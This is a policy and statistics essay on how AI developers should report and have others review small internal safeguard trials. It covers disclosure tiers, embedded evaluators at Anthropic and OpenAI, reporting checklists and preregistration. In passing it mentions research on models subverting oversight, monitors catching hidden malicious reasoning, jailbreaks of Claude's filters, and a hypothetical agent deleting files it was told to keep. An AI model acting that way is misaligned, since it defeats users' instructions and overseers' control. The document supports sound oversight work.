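### Whether the reviewer could publish bad news

METR's nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic gave the company the right to review the October 2025 text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would only check for confidential information, not approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, which is reassuring, but METR had broadly agreed with Anthropic, so this wasn't a severe test of the understanding.

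The May 2026 review provides better evidence that METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning harshly, because METR published its judgement that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But METR still agreed that the risk was very low, so the review doesn't show what would have happened if METR had considered the model dangerous. In both March and May, METR also published one review of the report it originally received and another that took account of expected corrections, so readers could see the original faults even if Anthropic later fixed them.

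For some earlier evaluations, METR had to submit its reports to companies for review and approval. A veto like this doesn't necessarily make a favourable verdict less convincing. If everyone knows that the company hired exactly one reviewer, her agreement still raises the chance that the company's claim is right to 75% in the opening example, and readers would notice if no verdict appeared. But if the company can quietly consult three equally careful, independent reviewers and announce that one agreed, that chance is only 60%. A veto may also lead a reviewer to soften her criticism before the company asks.

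The companies had no right to approve METR's Frontier Risk Report, but they could withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. Four companies took part publicly, and readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting details were removed without a note.

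METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these terms makes those conclusions more credible. The most damaging concession is probably letting companies withdraw silently, because a company with a very bad result can remove itself from the report altogether.

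### Making the claim fit the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, limit the strength of safety claims that rest on evidence companies can't publish. The limit would depend on who can examine that evidence.

*Public disclosure* is the default. Authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version so that others can rerun the test. If publication would create a serious risk, they can use *controlled disclosure*, in which a confidential panel examines the material and publishes a statement of 200 to 500 words on how well it supports the claim. *Restricted disclosure* is for evidence that even a confidential panel can't see. Authors must explain why the panel can't see it and narrow the claim to fit the evidence that others can examine. They may mention the restricted result as background, but they can't use it to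 argue that a model is safe enough to release.

Authors would also submit a *claim inventory* that lists each safety claim, the material needed to check it, the kind of disclosure and the main uncertainties. For each claim, they would state which version of the system they tested, which components were running, and whether they tested it in real use or only offline.

Few small trials become conference papers, but the same rule could apply to a sentence in a company's safety report. Suppose a company tests a filter meant to stop its coding model from helping with cyberattacks. It sends the same 40 harmful requests with and without the filter, and an automated judge counts 3 harmful answers with the filter and 8 without. The company also sends 200 ordinary programming questions, and the filter wrongly blocks two. It wants to announce that the filter is ready for release.

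| What the company would like to claim | What others can examine | Disclosure | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter rarely blocks ordinary questions | All 200 questions and answers | Public | It blocked 2 of 200, so the rate for similar questions is probably between 0.3% and 3.6% |
| The filter reduces help with attacks | The 80 transcripts, which only a reviewer may see because they would help attackers | Controlled | There were 3 harmful answers instead of 8, a difference that chance could explain |
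| The filter has worked well for employees | Nothing, because the company won't share their conversations | Restricted | Employees have reported no problems, which is background information only |
| The filter is ready for release | The evidence for the other claims | Depends on those claims | Nothing yet |

Even full publication wouldn't justify the claim about release, because 80 runs are too few to show that the filter works well enough. The kind of disclosure limits how strong a claim can be, but the evidence may justify only a much weaker one.

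A confidential reviewer could still improve what the public knows. Suppose she reads the 80 transcripts and finds that the judge mistook two harmful answers for refusals because they began with a warning. Both came from runs with the filter, so the true count is 5 harmful answers with the filter against 8 without it, and the p-value from Fisher's test rises from 0.19 to 0.55. She can publish the correction without revealing any of the requests. The company must then say only that it has no clear evidence yet that the filter helps.

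Readers should pay more attention to a reviewer's caveats than to her overall verdict. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an invented panel that finds adequate support for a claim that a model is below a danger threshold. The panel also notes that the automated judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that the calculation behind the claim didn't account for this. If the threshold were a harm rate of a few percent, that omission could change the conclusion.

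### Does secrecy make a true claim weaker?

A company's claim that a filter works can be true even if the company keeps the transcripts secret. The proposal limits what the company can ask others to believe, but the company can still act on its own evidence. An engineer who has read the transcripts may reasonably be 90% confident that the filter works, while an outsider who has read only the announcement may reasonably be 55% confident.

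A customer who counts only public evidence may choose the worse safeguard. Suppose one filter stops 95% of attacks in confidential tests, and another stops 60% in public ones. The customer will choose the second filter, even if the confidential result is correct. Weak public evidence is therefore a reason to ask for a confidential review rather than assume that the safeguard is bad.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also apply the rule to claims that a model has crossed a danger threshold, where it seems too strict. If a company warns that its safeguard has failed but can't show anyone the evidence, outsiders may still want to take precautions, because ignoring a true warning could do much more harm than investigating a false one. The company also usually gains less from exaggerating its failures than its successes, although alarming results can be good publicity.

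### Gaming the rule

A company could declare ordinary evidence too sensitive to publish. The proposal discourages it from withholding the evidence from everyone, because its claim would then be much weaker. The company has more reason to choose controlled disclosure for harmless material, since it can avoid public scrutiny and still make a fairly strong claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let the panel reject this choice, and a conference can refuse the paper, but the company can avoid the conference by publishing on its own website.

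Another gap in the inventory is that it lists the claims in a paper but not the trials behind them. A company that tested a filter five times could enter one successful result and disclose everything about it without mentioning the other four tests. An inventory for internal trials would also need to include how many times the company had tested the safeguard or close variants of it.

### Reviewers who depend on the company

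Few people are qualified to review these tests, and many of them have worked with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude academics who had received money from a leading AI company in the previous two years, and would have panel members step aside if they had written a paper with the company's staff in the previous five. These rules would exclude some well-informed people. Apollo Research, for example, is now assessing OpenAI's models. Its staff who wrote the anti-scheming study with OpenAI's researchers know those models unusually well, but they couldn't serve on a panel about OpenAI.

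Financial ties create a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, and is paying for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

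Refusing payment doesn't make a reviewer fully independent, because the company can still decline to invite her back. This is a good reason to discount her praise, but not to ignore everything she reports. If she publishes a damaging finding, it deserves more weight, because she had a reason to leave it out. Her dependence also matters less if a second reviewer, whom the company didn't choose, can see the same transcripts.

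### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December, Anthropic had largely done this for one organisation, while OpenAI had agreed to much narrower pilots.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic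 grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

These terms are better than those METR had for the Frontier Risk Report. They were apparently hard to get. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

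METR published reviews of two other sections of that risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The first appeared five days after Anthropic's announcement, so the new access probably contributed little to it.

### OpenAI's pilots

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI set out principles for its assessors on 22 September, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

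Apollo Research and Transluce have disclosed more about their terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December.

| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert oversight | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
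| Access | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| OpenAI's control over publication | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

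OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three former OpenAI safety researchers see the programme as a retreat from the promise, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

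Some of these terms would be a particular problem for a small unpublished trial. Suppose an OpenAI employee told Apollo that a safeguard had failed four times before it succeeded. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, though Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. If the trial used a model that OpenAI never released, Transluce couldn't publish the result at all. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would see them.

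### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and bring in an external auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members would review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. OpenAI says its new pilots support its commitments under the accord.

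The companies met officials on 3 December and, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim for the board committees to meet by the January date to review compliance. If the companies keep to this timetable, the auditors could start work a month before the standards for the controls they are auditing have to be settled.

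## How a small trial should be reported

A small trial needs a proper report even if the public never sees it. Suppose a company's safety report contains the sentence "An early internal trial showed that the safeguard substantially reduced harmful behaviour." The company might have seen 3 harmful runs in 40 with the safeguard and 8 in 40 without it, or 300 in 4,000 and 800 in 4,000. It might have tried one version of the safeguard or twelve. An outside reviewer can find out only if the team recorded these details at the time.

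### Thirteen things to write down

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | Readers take a result about one kind of harm for a result about safety in general |
| The model version, and the safeguards already running | Readers apply the result to another model, or credit the new safeguard with an old one's work |
| The intervention, in enough detail to repeat it | A later version gets the credit for an earlier version's result |
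| The comparator | A low rate of harm looks like an effect, although it was low to begin with |
| All the outcomes measured | The team reports only the outcome that improved |
| Raw counts with denominators | "Fell by more than half" hides the fact that the numbers were 3 and 8 |
| Intervals | Readers treat a rough estimate as exact |
| Exclusions, with reasons | The team drops inconvenient runs |
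| The stopping rule | The team keeps adding runs until the result looks good |
| The number of versions and trials | One lucky success looks like the only attempt |
| Changes of plan | A claim suggested by the data looks like a prediction |
| Side effects | A safeguard that makes the model useless looks like a success |
| Who had a stake in the result | Readers mistake the builders' judgement for an outsider's |

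*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template for claims about human participants. For a safeguard, an adapted version could read: "On [these tasks], adding [this safeguard] to [this model version] changed the rate of [this behaviour] by [estimate and interval], compared with [the other condition]." A team that can't fill in the brackets is probably claiming more than it tested.

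Counts matter because readers can use them to calculate an interval if the report omits it. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), a checklist for reporting medical pilots, gives the example of a heart procedure that succeeded in 30 of 30 patients. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 89% to 100%. If the report had said only "100%", readers could not have distinguished this result from success in three of three patients, for which the interval is 44% to 100%.

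In a small trial, a few exclusions can change the result. If the team drops two of the three harmful runs with the safeguard because a tool crashed, the comparison becomes 1 in 38 against 8 in 40, and the p-value from Fisher's test falls from 0.19 to 0.03. The crashes may be real, but a team that looks for them only in the harmful runs will miss any in the harmless runs. The team should set the rule for exclusions in advance, apply it to every run and report the result with and without the excluded runs.

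Stopping early can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a team plans a large trial, checks the p-value after each fifth of the runs and stops as soon as it is below 0.05. A useless safeguard then has about a 14% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Readers can't see this from the final counts, which look the same as if the team had always planned to stop there.

Changing the plan is often sensible, and pilots exist partly to show what needs changing. Eldridge and colleagues describe a trial of rapid surgery in which the investigators had assigned 11 patients when they noticed that the comparison group was also getting early operations, because quick medical clearance had put those patients on the surgical list. The investigators began assigning patients at diagnosis instead, and gave only the rapid-surgery group the faster assessment. An AI team might discover that its comparison runs had been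 passing through the new filter it was testing. The team should fix the mistake and report which runs came before the fix.

Side effects can matter more than the main result. Another of their examples is a pilot among people who had harmed themselves. Within a year, 34.4% of the treated group had harmed themselves again, compared with 12.5% of the group given usual care. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.0 to 13.1, and the groups had differed at the start, so the treatment may not have caused the difference. But because of these figures, the investigators proposed a different method of randomisation for the main trial.

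Readers can better judge who had a stake in an internal trial if they know whether the people who built the safeguard also graded the runs, who decided when to stop, and whether a product launch depended on the result. Knowing that the company funded the trial helps little, because everyone involved works for the company.

### Standards written for other studies

Most of this list comes from three existing standards, none of which fits a small safeguard trial. In their 26-item checklist, Eldridge and colleagues assume that a larger trial will follow. Investigators using it should explain why they chose the number of participants, state in advance what would make them go ahead with the larger trial, and say afterwards whether they will. Eldridge and colleagues advise against testing whether the treatment works. If investigators report an effect, they should usually give an interval without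 a p-value. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* lists unclear aims and poorly described analysis plans among the common faults of medical pilots.

This is good advice for a true pilot, but if a developer wants to know whether a safeguard works, readers need the rate in each group and the difference between them, however uncertain. The medical checklist also doesn't cover model versions, because the participants in medical trials are people.

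*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under these criteria, developers should say which version of the model they tested, whether it was the one they released, which safeguards were active and how hard they tried to get around them. They should give the number of runs and the uncertainty, and say whether anyone checked an automated grader against human graders. They should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether there were notable disagreements about it. All of this has to be in one document.

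The standard covers benchmark tests of capability, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for other kinds of study. Scores depend only on the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. None of the criteria covers how many versions of a safeguard a developer tried.

A vague claim about testing can easily be accepted, as it is in one of the passages that McCaslin and colleagues wrote as a model for developers. An invented company lists "unreported internal testing" as important evidence. It says that it assessed 12 threat scenarios, can't give details because they would be hazardous, and found that a higher risk rating wasn't warranted. Government experts then confirm the rating, partly because of this testing. It is reasonable for the company to keep the scenarios secret, but it could have said in how many of the 12 the model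 gave dangerous help.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has the most applicable statistical guidance. Its 33 guidelines include choosing a single main outcome in advance, setting rules for stopping the trial, and measuring harms the same way in both groups. But they are for trials that randomly assign people to use AI, so many concern recruitment, consent and participants' effort. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

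### A threshold of 0.005

The same guidelines set the threshold for new causal claims about AI at a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, because researchers in a young field have many choices in how they analyze data and early false positives set bad precedents. The threshold can be looser for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 participants per group. Researchers should also give the exact p-value and describe the evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" rather than as significant or not.

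Lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 makes useless safeguards pass a tenth as often. If a fifth of safeguards work and trials have 80% power, this raises the share of positive results that are correct from 80% to about 98%. The trial must be larger to keep the same power, or it will miss more safeguards that work. For example, if 3 of 40 runs with the safeguard are harmful, at least 15 of the 40 runs without it must be harmful for the p-value to fall below 0.005.

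Developers can often do enough extra runs to meet the threshold when testing a filter, but usually not when testing a training method, because each observation may require a separately trained model. Meeting the threshold also doesn't protect against a biased judge. The threshold is best used to decide whether a report may say that a new safeguard works, not whether the result is worth reporting, since counts and an interval can be reported for any trial.

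### Results before and after mitigation

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards, and report both results. A test with the safeguards on can't show whether a model that gives no dangerous help is refusing or doesn't know enough to help.

They illustrated this with four models that are now old. They first asked chemistry questions harmless enough not to set off any filters, then turned them into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but had answered only 45% of the questions correctly. An attacker who got past the safeguards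 would therefore probably gain more from o1 than from Gemini, even though both looked safe when tested with their safeguards on.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safety measures, so the chemistry scores are only a stand-in for what such versions could do. Removing safety measures can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests in which an OpenAI model did better with its safety measures than without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also makes a model less capable. A result measured without safety measures can therefore be too low.

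In a trial of an additional safeguard, the baseline could be runs with no safeguards or runs with the existing ones. Suppose 30 of 40 runs are harmful with no safeguards, 8 with the existing ones, and 3 when the developer adds the new one. The effect of the new safeguard is the fall from 8 to 3. The 30 is a measure of how much harm is possible if all the safeguards fail. A developer who reports only the fall from 30 to 3 credits the new safeguard with harm that the existing ones already prevented. It would also be worth running the new safeguard alone, to see whether it still works when the existing ones fail.

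### Fixing the plan without publishing it

*Preregistration* means depositing a dated plan before seeing any results. The plan includes the claim, the main outcome, the number of runs, the exclusion rule, the stopping rule and the method of analysis. The team may depart from the plan but has to say so.

The team can keep its plan confidential if it gives the plan to an outsider. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, an invented company tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance which results would raise its model's risk rating. The rating goes up if the model meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is that attackers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. The institutes could later confirm that the company hadn't changed the threshold.

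A company that doesn't want to show anyone its plan can publish a *cryptographic hash* of it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second file that gives the same string. The procedure has four steps:

1. The team writes the protocol and adds a long random string, so that outsiders can't discover the text by hashing guesses.
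2. It publishes the hash somewhere it can't change the date, such as an outside archive.
3. It runs the trial.
4. It later releases the protocol and the random string, and anyone can compute the hash and compare.

A match proves that this exact text existed by that date, but not that the trial came afterwards. Model runs are quick, so a team could run the trial on Monday, then write and deposit its plan on Tuesday. A match also doesn't prove that the team followed the plan, so readers have to check the plan against the report.

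A hash also doesn't show how many other protocols the company deposited. The company could publish hashes of 20 protocols for the same trial, each with a different main outcome, and later reveal only the one whose outcome succeeded. If the safeguard does nothing and the outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05.

A company that deposits hashes of its trial protocols could later open only the protocols whose trials went well. To prevent this, it can put all its hashes on one numbered public list and promise to open each protocol by a set date. Outsiders can then see how many it hasn't opened, although it could still leave a trial off the list. A protocol can also name a pool of 400 scenarios and say that a public lottery draw after the deposit will determine which 80 the team uses. The team might have run all 400 beforehand, but it couldn't have picked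 the 80 with the best results.

If the company has a reviewer it trusts, depositing the full text with her is better than publishing only a hash, because she can read the text and object to a poor outcome measure before the trial starts. The company can also publish the hash, so that outsiders don't have to rely on the reviewer for the date.

### The vague sentence, rewritten

Suppose the safeguard in the 40-run example is a monitor that checks an AI agent's commands before they run. If the company can publish everything, it could replace its sentence with this note (all the details beyond the counts of 3 and 8 are invented):

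> An AI agent did 80 file-management tasks, 40 with a command monitor and 40 without. It deleted a file it had been told to keep in 3 runs with the monitor (7.5%; 95% interval 3% to 20%) and 8 without it (20%; 10% to 35%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points worse with the monitor to 28 points better. The agent was version 4.2 of the model with its usual safety training and no other filter. The team fixed the number of tasks in advance, assigned them to the two conditions at random, ran each once and excluded no runs. The only other outcome it measured was whether the agent finished the task, which it did in 33 runs with the monitor and 36 without. This was the monitor's third version. The team tried the first two on 20 other tasks each and found deletions in 4 and 5 runs. It had planned to use an automated judge, but the judge missed a deletion in rehearsal, so two people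 graded the runs without knowing which had the monitor. One of them had helped to build it. The team started from the view that most such monitors achieve little, and now thinks there is about a 75% chance that this one reduces deletions on similar tasks. The monitor's instructions, the tasks and the transcripts are attached.

If the details would help attackers, the company could write:

> On 80 tasks, an AI agent took one kind of destructive action in 3 of 40 runs with a new safeguard and in 8 of 40 without it. Chance could explain the difference (95% interval from 3 percentage points worse to 28 better). The agent finished 33 of 40 tasks with the safeguard and 36 of 40 without. This was the safeguard's third version, and the first two showed no clear benefit. The team fixed the number of runs, the main outcome and the analysis in a protocol whose hash it published before the trial. It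 will release the protocol's text within a year, but it is withholding the model's name, the tasks and the safeguard's design. An outside reviewer paid by the company read the protocol and all 80 transcripts. She agreed with the counts and found no other trials of this safeguard in the company's records.

The private version keeps the main counts and the interval, but readers can't judge whether the "destructive action" was serious or whether the tasks were realistic, and they can't repeat the trial. The reviewer should therefore comment on those points as well as the counts. Neither note includes the word "substantially", because the trial doesn't provide enough evidence for it.

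### Is this too much to ask?

A team that changes its safeguard every week may object that the paperwork would take longer than the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams may find its demands challenging, but says a reduced version probably wouldn't solve the problem because the guidelines depend on one another. For example, preregistration offers little protection if the team doesn't report all the outcomes it registered. However, a company that has to publish either a full report or nothing may publish nothing, and outsiders then wouldn't see even the counts of 3 and 8.

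Most of the thirteen items, however, cover only what the team already knows. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. Their standard also gives full credit to a developer that ran no tests under alternative conditions if it explains why. A team that had no stopping rule can likewise say so in a few seconds, and readers will then know not to rely on the p-value. Preregistration and blind grading do take extra work, but a team can leave them out of an exploratory trial if it says so.

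It is harder to know whether such demands discourage publication. Eldridge and colleagues cite several studies that found published medical trials were better reported where journals or researchers had adopted the CONSORT checklist. Those studies can't show how many investigators gave up on publishing because of the checklist.

Developers already have places to publish short notes. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog, says the company will share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including sketches and ideas it is still exploring. It says the posts will be rigorous, though not full papers. *Announcing*, an OpenAI researcher's forum post about the launch, explains that the company's safety research was often too short or informal for its main blog. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also publishes research outside formal papers.

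These blogs make publishing easier, but a team with limited time may still prefer to write up a success. Short summaries can also omit the numbers. According to the summary of one study in Anthropic's index, monitoring both a model's reasoning and its outputs "successfully prevents" hidden malicious reasoning in current models. It is helpful that the claim is limited to current models, but someone who reads only the index doesn't learn how many attempts the monitoring caught.

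A note should also state the team's confidence as a number, so that outsiders can later check it against results. If a company publishes 40 notes, each making one claim with 75% confidence, about 30 of the claims should hold up in larger trials. If only 20 do, readers can discount the confidence stated in the next note. This check works only if the company doesn't choose which claims to follow up based on how likely it thinks they are to hold up. The note should also include the trial's counts, so that a reader who starts out more sceptical than the team can work out her own confidence in the claim.

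A team with only ten minutes should write down the claim, the comparator, both counts with their denominators and the number of versions it tried. It can reconstruct most of the rest later from the code and transcripts, but people may forget the versions that failed.

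## Which decisions a small trial can support

A team that has counted 3 harmful runs in 40 with a new safeguard and 8 in 40 without it could test the safeguard further, add it to a product, use it instead of an older one, or rely on it to justify releasing a model or continuing to train it. The same result can be good enough for one of these decisions and far too weak for another, because some mistakes do more harm than others.

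### Adding a safeguard and replacing one

Suppose a product with no protection is expected to cause $5 million of harm next year. A new safeguard would cost $1 million, including the computing power it uses and the harmless requests it blocks. After a small trial, the developer thinks the safeguard is equally likely to halve the harm or do nothing. Its expected benefit is half of $2.5 million, or $1.25 million, which is more than it costs, so it is worth adding.

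Suppose the same product already has a safeguard that costs 2 units and that the developer knows halves the harm. Switching to the new one saves 1 unit but adds 1.25 units of expected harm, because harm rises by 2.5 units if the new one does nothing. The developer should therefore keep the old safeguard, even though the evidence about the new one hasn't changed.

Running both safeguards isn't worthwhile either. If the new one works, it might halve the 2.5 units of harm that the old one lets through, preventing 1.25 units. It has an even chance of working, so adding it would prevent about 0.6 units on average, which is less than its cost of 1.

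In general, let $p$ be the probability that the new safeguard halves the harm, $H$ the expected harm without protection, $c$ the cost of the new safeguard and $s$ the saving from dropping the old one. Then

$$\text{add if}\quad p\,\frac{H}{2} > c, \qquad \text{replace if}\quad (1-p)\,\frac{H}{2} < s.$$

With the figures above, adding a safeguard requires a probability above 40%, and replacing one requires a probability above 60%. If the expected harm is 10 units instead of 5, these thresholds become 20% and 80%. So when the expected harm is greater, a developer needs less evidence to add a safeguard and more evidence to replace one that works.

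An outsider who hears only that a trial succeeded may not be able to make either decision, because the 38% to 71% range calculated earlier for one to ten trials includes both the 40% and 60% thresholds.

### Research and release

Further research can be worthwhile even if the new safeguard probably doesn't work. Suppose the developer with the old safeguard could find out for certain whether the new one works by running a trial that costs 0.1 units. If it works, the developer switches and saves 1 unit, so the trial is worth running if the new safeguard has more than a 10% chance of working.

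A release needs much stronger evidence. Suppose the product is still unreleased, would bring benefits worth 4 units and would have only the new safeguard. If the safeguard works, the release leads to losses of 3.5 units (1 for the safeguard and 2.5 in harm), which is less than the benefits. If it doesn't, the losses are 6 units, which is more than the benefits. The same comparison applies to further training, where the benefit is the value of a more capable model.

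| Decision | Net gain if the safeguard works | Net loss if it doesn't | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a decisive trial | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Add the safeguard where there is none | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| Replace the old safeguard | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Release the product | 0.5 | 2 | 80% |

The probability needed is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Other figures could change the order. A product with enormous benefits might be worth releasing even without a safeguard, in which case the trial doesn't affect the decision.

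Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot that supported only further research. In 2024, eight people carried out basic biology procedures in a laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which left little room for improvement. The company concluded that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts thought and co-sponsored a larger study. That was a sensible use of the pilot, but it would have been a mistake to cite it as evidence that Claude was safe.

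### Why Claude Opus 4 got more protection

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models, without having established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these protections, known as ASL-3. Language models trained as filters screen requests and answers to block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and security measures make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

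Part of the evidence came from a small trial that Anthropic reported in the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *Uplift* here means a group's average score divided by the control group's.

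| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

All the participants made critical errors, even those with Opus 4. Anthropic's analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which Anthropic judged too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

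The small size of the groups supports that judgement. In its description of the trial, Anthropic doesn't say what the ± figures represent. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift from Opus 4 runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, it runs from 0.8 to 7.6. Either way, the true uplift could easily be above 2.8.

Other evidence pointed towards caution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. In two automated tests of long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72. Anthropic treated a score below 0.5 as reassuring and one above 0.8 as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. But Opus 4 performed poorly in important areas, and the specialists saw it make errors that would have stopped many attackers.

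Anthropic applied the higher protections without concluding from this evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous. Its policy also requires them when the company hasn't determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and Anthropic said when it released Opus 4 that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. It kept evaluating the model and said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. This resembles the decision to add a safeguard in the example above. Weak evidence of danger was enough because the possible harm was enormous, the burden of the protections was moderate, and Anthropic could reverse the decision.

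But this trial tested capability, and it gave Anthropic a reason to want protection without showing that the filters worked. To test the filters, the company relied on separate attempts to get past them, including a programme that paid outsiders for successful attacks. These attempts exposed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it found remedies.

Anthropic also used the trial to help justify the opposite decision about Sonnet 4, which it released with its older, weaker protections. This decision needs stronger evidence, because a mistake would mean releasing a dangerous model with too little protection, while a mistake about Opus 4 would mean needlessly blocking some users' harmless questions. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, which is reassuring. But the trial used an earlier version of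 Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, and on the two virology tasks the model scored 0.55 and 0.64, in the range where Anthropic's rules call for more evaluation. The best support for the decision came from Deloitte's specialists, who found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly below Opus 4.

### Evidence as permission to train

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that would put the burden of proof on a company that wants to start a large reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The company would first write a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should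 likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

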